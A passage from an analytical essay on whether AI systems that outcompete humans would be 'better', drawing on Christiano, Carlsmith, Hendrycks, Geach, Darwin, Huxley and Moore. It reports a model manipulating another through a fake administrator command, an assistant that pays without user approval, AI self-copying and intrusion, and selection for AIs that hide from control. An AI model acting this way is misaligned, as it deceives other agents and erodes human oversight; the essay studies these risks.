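People might learn the new convention too. Go players have already learned from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, says that top players now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and that these have become the new norm in competitions. But Go is an easy case. A good sequence helps even the first person who plays it, so it doesn't need a threshold number of adopters. The players also had time to study. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters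 could see exactly what the AI did but couldn't type fast enough to match it. A convention that required 300-word replies in under a second would exclude people even if they understood it perfectly.

Machines may also adopt conventions that are strange or easy to abuse. Duffy and colleagues had a model playing Turkey try to win over six hostile powers, all played by another model, Mistral-Small. One method was to insert a fake administrator's command into Turkey's messages. This worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, but it improved relations more than twice as much. A human player would probably have dismissed the command. A negotiator in a market full of such models would need to know which messages they obey, and experience with people would be a poor guide.

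However, machines won't necessarily share a convention with each other, as the two versions of DORA showed. Suppose half the population are machines, divided equally among four new conventions that don't work together. Each new convention then scores 3 × 12.5%, or about 0.38, while the old human one scores 0.5. Human conventions could therefore survive as a common language, much as a Finn and a Korean may do business in English. Today's language models already share these conventions because they all learned from human text. How long this lasts may depend on whether their developers agree on something better, and on how much of the machines' business is still with people.

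## Whether values affect who wins

The rules of Diplomacy give every player the same goal, so Diplodocus and its human opponents differed only in how they pursued it. Outside a game, rivals often have different goals. A charity, a gambler and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips might all bid for the same building. If some goals make winning easier, a machine with such a goal could outcompete us even if it were no more capable than we are.

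### Any goal, but not the same chances

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*. He argued, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and final goals to axes at right angles on a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

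A chess program, for example, looks for moves that raise its estimated chance of winning. If an engineer reversed the sign of that estimate, the program would try just as cleverly to lose. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He discusses both AIXI, which nobody can build, and agents that are physically possible.

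The thesis is about which minds can exist, and it doesn't imply that they would all compete equally well. A brilliant machine whose only goal was to switch itself off would not keep customers or land for long. One that wanted to write a single perfect poem might stop competing once it had finished.

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, gives a reason to think that agents with many different goals compete on similar terms. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it survives and gathers resources. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The charity and the paperclip machine both need to buy the building first, and until one of them has it, their different goals may hardly matter.

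### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, turned this idea into an argument about the long-term future. He imagined that an *unaligned* AI, one that is trying to bring about something people don't want, controls 1% of the world's resources, and that people control the other 99%. He asked whether people could expect to decide what happens to 99% of everything in the end. The argument that they could, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, has four steps:

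1. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources.
2. Each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can.
3. The AI and the 99 groups are then in the same position, so each can expect the same share.
4. Together, the 99 groups can expect 99%.

Step 2 assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-term influence, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that gains about as much. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. If the AI makes money by designing batteries, people can have their own AIs design batteries and keep the money those designs earn. The influence people gain must also be flexible, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run and will need to decide later how to use it.

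The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening mark, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same plan. Both would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have one. The proof works without describing the winning plan, but in a real contest somebody has to find the plan and understand it. Wei Dai, who discussed the assumption with Christiano under the post, objected that people may be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them.

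Copying also favours whichever values are more common. Working with people who share your aims is a good strategy, but it helps less when few people share them. Christiano concluded that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the other way round. The assumption therefore offers human values little protection if unaligned machines already control most of the world. Another commenter wondered how people would reach the favourable starting point. He expected unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources if people failed to align their AIs but used them anyway.

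Christiano thought the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on. Twenty-three readers estimated the probability that he was right about this, and the median was 28%. These readers were self-selected, so the figure shows only that his view was controversial among people who had thought about it.

### Where copying fails

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that engineers might learn to build clever machines without learning to choose the machines' goals. If every such machine ended up with the goal of making paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else.

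Values can be hard to pass on to other successors too. It may be easier to build a large organisation that maximises quarterly sales than one that pursues what its members care about. Children also grow up with values of their own, so a sixteenth-century noble with exact wishes for our century could not reliably make us carry them out. Even people who keep their values may have trouble combining them with other people's. Two machines with precisely defined goals could agree on a compromise and build a single successor to pursue it. People who haven't worked out what they want can't do that, though Christiano thought they could cooperate well enough by dividing what they produced or drawing lots for it.

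An AI that serves us could also lose because it has people to protect. It has to keep us alive, both because we want to live and because it may need us to tell it what else we want. A paperclip machine could threaten to release a plague, and we couldn't threaten it with the same thing because it doesn't get ill. Machines have other weaknesses, such as needing power stations and chip factories, so either side could have the advantage.

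A rival could also change our minds instead of killing us. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, anyone who can manipulate the owner can redirect the AI. Some values may be easier to spread than others, perhaps because they fit into a slogan. An AI working for us could supply as much information as the persuasive AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did. But some of what that AI supplied was false, and an honest AI couldn't make things up as a rival might.

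Some threats can be impossible to copy even when both sides are equally fragile. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents have one set of values, X, and 1% have another, Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If they carried out the threat, they would lose the 1% they could otherwise expect, while the X-agents would lose 99%. A group of X-agents with 1% of the resources can't do the same, because the 98 other groups it would be threatening share its values. However, the Y-agents have little reason to make the threat if they expect the majority to refuse.

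An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives could also use productive technologies that more cautious agents would consider too dangerous. Christiano worried less about this because he thought somebody was more likely to destroy the world on purpose than by accident. He also considered whether we might live in a simulation, but saw no particular reason it would break the assumption.

### Spending and growth

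The last failure on Christiano's list requires no threats or lies. People want holidays, hospitals and birthday presents as well as influence over the distant future, while an unaligned AI might want only the influence. If the AI has 1 unit of resources and invests all of it, while people have 99 and invest a tenth, the AI's share of everything invested is

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9.2%

So it could end up with about nine times the influence that its original wealth would suggest.

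Christiano called this a one-time advantage, and it is if people put their 9.9 units away and never touch them. Their fund then grows as fast as the AI's, and the AI's share stays at 9.2%. But people might keep spending part of what they earn. If investments return 5% a year, and people spend a fifth of each year's return while the AI spends nothing, the AI's wealth grows by 5% a year and theirs by 4%. If the AI starts with 1% of all wealth, it catches up after t years, where

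(1.05 / 1.04)ᵗ = 99

t = ln 99 / ln(1.05 / 1.04) ≈ 480

For a long time this would hardly be noticeable. After a century, the AI would have only 2.6% of the total. But 480 years after drawing level, it would have 99%. A larger difference in growth shortens the wait considerably:

| AI's yearly growth, if people's wealth grows by 4% | Years for the AI to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|
| 5% | 480 |
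| 8% | 122 |
| 14% | 50 |

No economy has grown at a constant rate for centuries, so these figures only illustrate how a small difference in spending can add up. They also assume that people do nothing to stop the AI's share from growing. A tax that took a fifth of the AI's returns would cut its growth to 4% and keep its share at 1%. Christiano mentions a tax on savers as a possible answer, but a majority has to introduce the tax while they still have the power to collect it.

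Any patient agent would have the advantage here. A human foundation that reinvested everything it earned would gain on its neighbours as fast as the AI. But to keep up, people would have to give up some of the things they want influence for.

### Races that everyone regrets

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition even if engineers learn how to give them to machines. He distinguished labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values favour. When parents hire a night nurse, the nurse does the work, the parents' concern directs it and the baby benefits. In ordinary jobs the three overlap, because most people work largely for their own ends and benefit. But human values could still direct the work even if machines did nearly all of it and wages collapsed.

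Carlsmith also distinguished races that everyone regrets from contests in which good values are at a real disadvantage. Arms races are typically the first kind. If two countries each spend 10% of their income on weapons, and would be just as safe if each spent 2%, a treaty could save each of them 8% of its income. The treaty may be hard to negotiate and enforce, but neither country's values give it an advantage, and both would be glad to stop.

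A treaty wouldn't end an arms race if one country loved building weapons for its own sake. Carlsmith imagined agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for no further reason, and called them locusts. In a race to settle empty regions of space, for instance, an agent might be able to travel 1% faster by burning all of a region's resources as fuel. Agents that wanted to build something there, even paperclips, would agree to a speed limit, because otherwise they would win the regions and have nothing left to build with. A locust wouldn't have that reason to agree, because it wants to burn the resources. Others could offer it something to stay out of one region, but it would accept only if the offer helped it grow faster elsewhere. A rival that copied the locust's strategy would have to destroy the resources it was competing for.

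How much the locust gains depends on how easily settlers can defend their regions. If defence takes few resources, whoever reaches a region first can hold it. A locust that starts at one end of a long row of regions and travels 1% faster than an ordinary settler starting at the other end would then get only 50.2% of the row. If attackers usually win, the settler must match the weapons of an opponent that puts all its resources into them, and may have little left to enjoy.

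An agent could also be at a disadvantage if it refuses to lie, steal or cause suffering, or if it stops to think about whether its goals are worth pursuing. When pressed by a questioner, Carlsmith conceded that he was choosing the rivals that would cause good values the most trouble. Locusts matter only if something produces them. An engineer could build them on purpose, but competition might also produce them without anyone intending it.

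### Selection without intent

Bostrom had described such a process in 2004. He imagined a future in which minds can copy themselves, and suggested that minds that put everything into multiplying could outcompete those that spent time on hobbies or play. This could happen even if no mind wanted it, because the ones that multiplied fastest would become the most numerous.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that something similar will happen to AI. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. None of these requires DNA. AI companies offer many systems, customers keep some and drop others, and developers base new systems on the successful ones. Since selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic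 towards others, Hendrycks expected the most successful AIs to care little for people.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, for traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI that helps its developers build cleverer but less understandable AIs counts as selfish, even if it was only doing what they asked. So selection could favour selfish traits without producing a machine that wants anything for itself. For example, one version of an office assistant might ask its user to approve every payment, while another pays without asking. If the second version's market share grows 10% a month relative to the first's because it saves time, it will go from 1% of the market to half in about four years, although nobody decided that people should lose control of their payments.

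*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, gives the best-developed reply. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Natural selection in the wild usually favours animals that look after themselves, but when people choose which animals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want. Developers decide which AIs to copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Developers also have reasons to reject an AI that deceives them or tries to take control.

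Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AIs could be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might select machines for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerously selfish if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control. They consider the objection that a selfish AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders, but reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain how it became selfish.

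Part of this dispute is about the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if its own survival is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want, and breeders have good reason to reject such a machine. Their argument works less well for the payment assistant, because customers chose it for the trait that reduced their control. Breeders who control reproduction remove only the traits they can see and dislike.

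In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They were more worried about breeder scenarios than Boudry is. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains one reason. Farmers selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect people's ability to control their breeding, whereas developers select AIs for mental abilities that might help them get round their controls.

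Boudry replied that the dangerous scenario is further away than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to find. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses will miss it about nine times out of ten, but a million uses will produce about 100 failures. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by breaking into other computers. They admit that this is not yet evolution, because selection requires copies that vary, but self-copying would remove one obstacle to evolution.

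If AIs ever multiply and vary on their own, incomplete attempts to remove them could make matters worse. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that imperfect control will select for traits that help AIs escape it, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave the hardiest bacteria alive. For example, 100 programs in a million might be good at hiding, and each sweep might delete 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the hidden ones. If the survivors multiply back to a million after each sweep, the hidden programs make up 0.5% of the population after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three.

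Selection could therefore favour bad values, but there is little evidence that it has begun to. People still decide which leading systems to build and release, though it is less clear whether they can tell what they are selecting for.

### When cooperative values win

Competition doesn't always reward selfishness. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for computer programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. In each round, both earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they betrayed each other, while a program that betrayed a cooperating partner earned 5 and left it with nothing. A simple program called tit for tat won both tournaments. It cooperated in the first round, then copied whatever its partner had just done. In matches of ten rounds, it compares with a program that always betrays as follows:

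| Program | Points against tit for tat | Points against the betrayer |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always betray | 14 | 10 |

The betrayer beats tit for tat by 14 to 9. But tit for tat scores so well against other tit for tat players that its average score is higher than the betrayers' once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population (about 6%).

Customers can also reward cooperative values. The world has hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, largely because people feed dogs. Boudry and Friederich add the example of airlines, which became safer while competing fiercely, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. They concede that regulators may find AI harder to control, since it has far more uses than an aeroplane and engineers understand it much less.

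These successes all depend on the stronger party needing something from the others. Tit for tat works because the players meet again and can punish betrayal. A powerful AI might keep its promises to other AIs, which could retaliate, but break its promises to people, who couldn't. It might still respect our property to protect its own, since a rule that let the strong rob the weak would also let a stronger machine rob it. But machines might agree on a rule that protected only machines, so cooperative values can win without benefiting people.

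### Limiting competition

If some bad values have a real advantage, good values may need protection from competition. Christiano points out that a majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. Carlsmith considers bans on creating agents that value growth for its own sake, and limits on copying, weapons and the settlement of space. Bostrom argued in 2004 that controlling the course of evolution would require a *singleton*, a single decision-maker at the top able to enforce its rules everywhere.

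Any such rule must specify which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that governments will find it difficult to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose testing the model and also assessing the whole system around it for its capacity to evolve. This could be difficult in cases like the payment assistant, where the change that mattered happened gradually across a market and no single version was dangerous.

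Limits also restrain only those who obey them. If one group of countries holds its growth to 4% a year while a rival with 1% of the wealth grows by 14%, the rival will catch up in about 50 years. The limits would therefore have to cover nearly everyone, and whoever enforced them would have to be stronger than anyone who might resist. If the enforcers turned out to be cruel or incompetent, no competitor could replace them. Carlsmith was reminded of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

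Even well-meaning enforcers could do harm by preventing improvements. Guilds and monopolies have often kept out rivals whose work was better or cheaper, and a world government that stopped all dangerous competition might also stop most experiments. Carlsmith still concluded that the best futures would probably require considerable control, at least over locusts. His case is more convincing for a narrow ban on building such agents than for general limits on growth, because a narrow ban would still allow most other competition.

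The enforcers would also have to decide which values deserve protection. Christiano is fairly relaxed about values changing between generations, partly because he thinks later generations may understand more than we do. If his sixteenth-century noble could have limited competition to preserve the values of his day, he might have protected hereditary rank and the persecution of heretics.

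## What "better" can mean

Protecting some values from competition requires a standard for choosing them. One possible standard is step 4 of the argument, that what outcompetes us is better. But "better" has at least four senses, and winning is much stronger evidence of some than of others.

### Four senses and a weed

Canadian fleabane is a tall North American weed with small, dull flowers, and it now grows all over Europe. Suppose it gets into a bed of pansies in an English garden, and after three summers without weeding, no pansies are left. Is the fleabane better than the pansies?

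It is *better at* filling an untended flower bed, since a single plant can release many thousands of seeds that drift on the wind. It is worse at other things, such as flowering in January.

Whether the change is *better for* someone depends on who they are. It is worse for the gardener, who wanted pansies, but better for insects that feed on fleabane and for the neighbour who sells the gardener new pansies.

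Whether a plant is *good of its kind* depends on which kind we mean. A fleabane that is healthy and full of seed may be a good fleabane, but it is a poor garden flower, and it would not become a good pansy however many other plants it outcompeted.

The fleabane would be *better outright* if its presence in that bed made the world a better place, apart from any task, kind or beneficiary. Most people would probably say it makes no difference. Anyone who disagreed would need a reason beyond the number of seeds it produces.

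The same senses apply to a machine that displaces human workers. Suppose a company that collects overdue bills replaces its telephone staff with a program, and the average results for each unpaid bill are as follows:

| Collector | Money recovered | Cost of the work | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | £60 | £20 | £40 |
| Program | £50 | £1 | £49 |

The program replaces the staff even though it is worse at recovering debts. It is better only at making money for this company, so winning doesn't show that it is better at the staff's job. The change is better for the company's owners and worse for the staff, and its effect on the debtors depends on how the program treats them. The program may also be good software without being a good colleague, as the staff may have been to one another. To decide whether the change makes the world better, we would have to weigh all these gains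 and losses, and the company's accounts record only some of them.

### A good what?

The philosopher Peter Geach thought that "good" needs a noun to set its standard. In *Good and Evil* (1956), he divided adjectives into two types. A *predicative* adjective has a meaning that we can separate from the noun. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a sharp-eyed but colour-blind friend can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. The meaning of an *attributive* adjective depends on its noun. "Big" is attributive, because a big flea is an animal but not a big animal. "Good" is attributive too, so you can't learn that something is a good car by hearing from one friend that it is a car and from another that it is good.

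Geach argued that "good" has a single meaning even though the standard it sets varies with the noun. He compared it to "the square of", which has only one meaning even though squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 trebles it. Just as the square is definite once we have a number, the standard is definite once we have a noun and understand it. Someone who doesn't know that hygrometers measure humidity, for example, doesn't yet know what a good hygrometer is.

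Geach could therefore call a man a good burglar without approving of him. He also noticed that something can be good as one kind of thing without being good as another. A tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke is not necessarily a good human act. Step 4 relies on the same kind of inference if it goes from "a good competitor" to "a good mind" or "a good successor".

Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed Geach's idea. Thomson (2009), in *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good*, starts from the different ways things can be good. She uses the term "activity goodness" for cases such as being good at dancing or carpentry. In her book *Normativity*, she considers whether calling a person good is the same as calling a toaster good, according to an MIT News report on a conference about the book.

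Thomson argued that only some kinds of thing set a standard for what counts as a good one, and she called these kinds "goodness-fixing". Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does. But a pebble is only a small stone, and knowing that doesn't tell you what would make one good. One pebble may be better than another for skimming across a pond, but that standard comes from the person skimming it. Thomson also denied that good toasters and good dancers share a further property of simply being good.

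### Which noun fits a machine?

If Geach and Thomson are right, someone who calls a machine better than us has to supply a noun that applies to both and sets a standard. The machine's name doesn't set one. Geach imagined a guest in a country house who overhears a conversation about Seggie without knowing whether Seggie is a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog. If somebody says that Seggie is good, the guest can't tell what the praise means. "Astra is better than we are" leaves out the same information.

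Several nouns fit both people and machines, but they set different standards:

| Noun | What a good one does |
|---|---|
| Calculator | Gets sums right, quickly |
| Agent | Reaches its goals in many situations |
| Partner | Keeps agreements and considers the other side's interests |
| Mind | Hard to say |

A machine that broke its promises whenever doing so helped it achieve its goals could be a better agent than you and, for the same reason, a worse partner. Legg and Hutter's formula measures success as an agent, so we couldn't use even a perfect score to decide whether to go into business with the machine.

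When people talk about superior intelligence, they usually mean a better mind, and there is some reason to think that the noun "mind" sets a standard for what counts as better. Geach said that "a good eye" and "a good stomach" have clear meanings. A mind has functions too, such as noticing, remembering and reasoning, so a mind that believed whatever it had heard last would be a bad one.

However, what makes a stomach good depends on the animal it belongs to. A cow's stomach is excellent at digesting grass but would suit a cat poorly. Similarly, a human mind serves a human life, while a machine's mind might serve a company, a scientific project or purposes of its own. "Mind" may therefore be more like "animal". We know what makes a good sheepdog, but it is hard to see how to decide whether an octopus is a better animal than a sheepdog.

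The comparison with "animal" seems closer to the truth, although "mind" is not as empty as "pebble". Being unable to learn from evidence would probably count against any mind. But this minimum standard would not rank two minds that both met it, and it has nothing to do with whether a mind is kind or whether we should be glad it exists.

Philosophers of religion face a similar difficulty. If a thing can only be good as a member of a kind, and God is the only one of his kind or belongs to no kind, "God is good" might be nonsense. One answer is that attributive adjectives such as "good" can take their standards from something other than a kind. A role could supply the standard for an unfamiliar machine, since we can ask whether it is a good tutor or a good judge without knowing what sort of mind it has. But people created those roles for their own purposes. A machine that was the world's best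 tutor would meet a human standard, and its makers might have to build it to care about some things that human tutors care about.

### Whether anything is good outright

Geach denied that anything could be "just good or bad". He thought that "thing" and "event" were too empty to set a standard. When conspirators killed Julius Caesar, the killing was bad for him as a living creature, but it suited his ambition to have people worship him as a god. We can also ask whether the killers acted well or badly. But Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good *event*. If he was right, the claim that a machine's victory would be simply better has no meaning.

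Geach's opponents have a strong counterexample in the nuclear missile. Someone can think the missile is terrible while admitting that it works perfectly. The standard for "terrible" can't come from the noun "missile" here, because by that standard the missile is excellent. Geach might turn to a different noun and say that building the missile was a bad human act.

That answer isn't available when nobody acts. Suppose a landslide could go down one side of a valley and kill one person, or go down the other and kill a hundred others. Neither outcome is better for everyone, but most of us would say the second is worse. We could say this is because it is worse for more people, but the number matters only if harms to different people add up to a total. A total that belongs to no particular person is close to what believers in outright value have in mind.

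The landslide is a good reason to keep the fourth sense of "better", but it doesn't show what makes one outcome better than another. Geach complained that the philosophers he called Objectivists, who believed in outright goodness, had never explained this either. They described goodness as a "non-natural" attribute, unlike redness or sweetness. Geach compared this to learning that the number 7 is not a written figure and concluding that it must be a non-natural figure.

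Step 4 needs another premise whichever side is right. If nothing is good outright, winning can't show that something is. If some things are good outright, we still need a reason to think that winners are among them.

### Darwin and the word "higher"

Nineteenth-century biologists faced a version of step 4. Many felt that life had progressed, and Charles Darwin had to work out whether natural selection implied that it had. In a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker dated 31 December 1858, he doubted that anyone had a "definite idea what is meant by higher", except for groups that can loosely be compared with man.

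He expected that if the animals and plants of a remote geological period had to compete with the present inhabitants of the same area, the older ones would lose and die out. In this one sense, he accepted that modern species were higher. He called it "competitive highness" and wished he could invent a better expression.

Darwin stressed that this differed from highness in the usual sense. He imagined *Typhlops*, a blind, wormlike snake, driving out earthworms. He considered the snake a degraded member of its class, but any snake has a more complex body than a worm. If the snake won, the country's inhabitants would become more complex overall, even though the winner was a degraded form. He found it just as easy to believe that the earthworms would win.

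Canadian fleabane was another of his examples. He wrote that it must have some advantage over European plants to have spread as it had, "yet who could discover it?" In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he argued that British species were higher than those of New Zealand in the competitive sense, because so many had spread there and hardly any had come the other way. He added that even the most skilful naturalist couldn't have foreseen this by examining the species. Calling the British species "higher" in this sense therefore describes their success without explaining it.

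Darwin's prediction about which species would win could be checked against evidence. He believed that species from large continents would usually beat Australian ones, and told Hooker that he would have to concede if more than one or two Australian plants had really established themselves in India. He also expected long competition to eventually make living things higher "in every sense of the word", but admitted that this was very hard to test.

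### Whether "the fittest survive" is empty

Critics have made a similar complaint about Darwin's whole theory. Fitness is supposed to explain why some organisms survive. But if "the fittest" simply means "those that survive", the explanation is that the survivors survive, which would be true whatever happened.

In 1979, Susan Mills and John Beatty replied that fitness is a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. A sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, an organism can be fit even if it dies young. Suppose two genetically identical fleabanes grow side by side, and a dog digs up one before it can set seed. They were equally fit because they had the same disposition to survive and reproduce in that place. Their outcomes differed only by luck. On this view, fitness can explain survival without meaning the same thing as survival.

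The philosopher Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, later defined fitness more exactly, as an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population, over a specified number of generations, because of its heritable physical traits.

Which of two organisms is fitter can depend on how many generations we count. In *Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober examines several challenges to defining fitness as an organism's expected number of offspring, including why it should be measured over one generation. For example, one strain of a weed might double its numbers every year, while another quadruples in wet years and halves in dry ones. If wet and dry years are equally common, the second strain has the higher average growth factor per year, 2.25 compared with 2. But after five wet years and five dry ones, the first strain has multiplied by 1,024 and the second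 by only 32.

Some philosophers still think the slogan has little content, because organisms disposed to survive will of course tend to survive. The interesting claims are that a particular plant has this disposition in a particular garden, and that its seeds, say, give it that disposition.

"It is better because it outcompetes us" has little content if "better" means "disposed to outcompete us", and even then it holds only under particular conditions. A debt collection program that outcompetes human collectors might lose its whole market if a court ruled that debtors had a right to speak to a person. If "better" means wiser, kinder or more valuable, supporters of the claim need evidence that the machine has those qualities, as well as evidence of its commercial success.

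### Huxley's garden

Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist who had defended Darwin in public for decades, thought the word "fittest" had also confused people about ethics. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he remarked that "fittest" suggests "best", and "best" has a "moral flavour". But which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the survivors might be nothing but lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the tiny organisms that turn snow red.

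*Evolution and Ethics: Prolegomena*, an introduction Huxley added the following year, describes a walled garden in southern England. The gardener removes the native plants and grows foreign ones. If he left, weeds would soon choke them, and in a century or two little would remain but foundations. The weeds are the fittest because they suit the local conditions, and "only in that respect". The gardener judges plants by their use or beauty. He can also improve them without any struggle for existence, by choosing which seedlings to keep. People bred the prize pansy from a wild flower this way.

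If virtue and success don't always go together, nobody can infer one from the other without looking at the particular case. Huxley went further than this point requires, claiming that virtue is in all respects opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence, because it calls for restraint and for helping others to survive. The success of tit for tat shows that his claim is too strong.

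He also considered the objection that gardeners are themselves products of nature, so gardening can't be opposed to natural processes. He accepted that people are as much a part of nature as any weed, but replied that if it was illogical to call the two processes antagonistic, he was "sorry for logic". His better answer was that nature's products oppose one another all the time. Foxes and rabbits both evolved, for example, and foxes eat rabbits.

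Huxley compared the garden to an English settlement in Tasmania, where the colonists clear the native vegetation, drive out the animals and bring in their own crops and livestock. He then imagined an administrator with powers far beyond ours, who would secure the colony by removing its native rivals, "whether men, beasts, or plants". To the Tasmanians, the gardener was an invader. A gardener's standard is only what is better for the gardener, so refusing to judge by victory doesn't settle whose standard we should use instead.

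### Moore against Spencer

The philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", took evolution as a guide to how people should live. According to Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, he reasoned that because no government interferes with competition among other living things, none should interfere with competition among people.

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore objected that Spencer constantly used "more evolved" as though it meant "higher". Darwin's theory makes no such claim, because it explains only which organisms survive, and those may be good or bad. Moore cited the popular belief that Europeans were a higher race because they had tended to outlast the North American Indians, and commented drily that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us".

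Moore used the term *naturalistic fallacy* for the mistake of defining goodness as a property that science can study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, he found it in evolutionary ethics and in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, who valued only pleasure. His test was whether the question "Is it good?" remains open once we know that a thing has the property. We can sensibly ask, "This plant spreads faster, but is it better?" but not, "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"

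The test proves less than Moore thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness could likewise turn out to be some natural property, even if the question seems open now. But the test shows that "better" doesn't mean "spreads faster", so anyone who thinks they are the same property has to argue for it.

Moore noticed that Spencer might have held a more defensible view, since he also wrote as though life were good only when it brings more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. On that view, being more evolved is at most a sign of being better, and a reliable one only if more evolved life is also, on the whole, more pleasant. Moore thought this would be extremely hard to prove. Anyone who welcomes AI successors simply because they would win needs to show a similar link between winning and whatever makes a life or a world good.

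### The evolutionary naturalist's reply

An evolutionary naturalist today can drop Spencer's definition and still challenge Huxley and Moore. Nuccetelli observes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists now seem able to claim that their challenge doesn't depend on defining an ethical concept in natural terms or on inferring what people ought to do from the facts.

One version of the challenge holds that kindness and loyalty seem good to us because ancestors who cared for their children and kept faith with their neighbours left more descendants, and we inherited their feelings. We would have these feelings whether or not anything was good outright. It concludes that our conviction that kindness matters more than winning is itself a product of competition, and has no better origin than the winners we use it to judge.

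Critics can reply that evolution also gave us eyesight and the ability to count, which we rightly trust. The naturalist answers that our ancestors needed to see real cliffs and count real wolves, so the truth of their beliefs helps to explain why they survived. Moral feelings could have helped them just as much even if there were no moral truths. Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, which leaves doubt about how anyone could know what is better outright.

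But this challenge does not support step 4. Huxley had already pointed out that immoral feelings evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. If the origin of our feelings discredits every judgement of outright value, it also discredits the judgement that the winner is better.

The naturalist can best defend step 4 with a more modest claim, that success is evidence of value. Whatever has beaten many rivals over a long time must have solved many problems, and its solutions may include things we have other reasons to value, such as knowledge or an ability to cooperate. Darwin similarly hoped that competition would eventually make living things higher in every sense.

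How good this evidence is depends on what the contest rewarded. Gardeners kept the pansy seedlings they found most attractive, so the pansy's success is good evidence that people like it, while the fleabane's success is evidence about its seeds. If the debt collection program won its market by explaining bills clearly and offering repayment plans people could afford, its success is some evidence that it treats debtors well. If it won by frightening pensioners into paying money they didn't owe, its success is evidence that it treats them badly.

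## Whether a winning successor would be a good one

Suppose machines have outcompeted people in every contest that matters, and now own the land and run the governments. Whether the world is better for it depends on what the machines are like, and two imaginary examples help show where people disagree.

The *unconscious winner* is a network of companies staffed only by software. It mines, builds and trades brilliantly, but nothing in it feels anything, and nobody is left to enjoy what it makes. Bostrom compared a future like this to "a Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence*.

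The *flourishing winner* is a civilisation of conscious machines. They have friends, make discoveries and are glad to be alive, but they care most about things that mean nothing to us, such as arranging asteroids in patterns that only they can appreciate.

Both successors have beaten us equally thoroughly, so anyone who would rather leave the universe to one than to the other is judging them by something besides winning.

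### Inevitable or welcome

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who has won the Turing Award, is probably the most eminent researcher to welcome *succession*, in which AI takes over from people as the most powerful kind of being. In a 2023 talk, he argued that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In 2025 he told Patel that it was inevitable, for four reasons:

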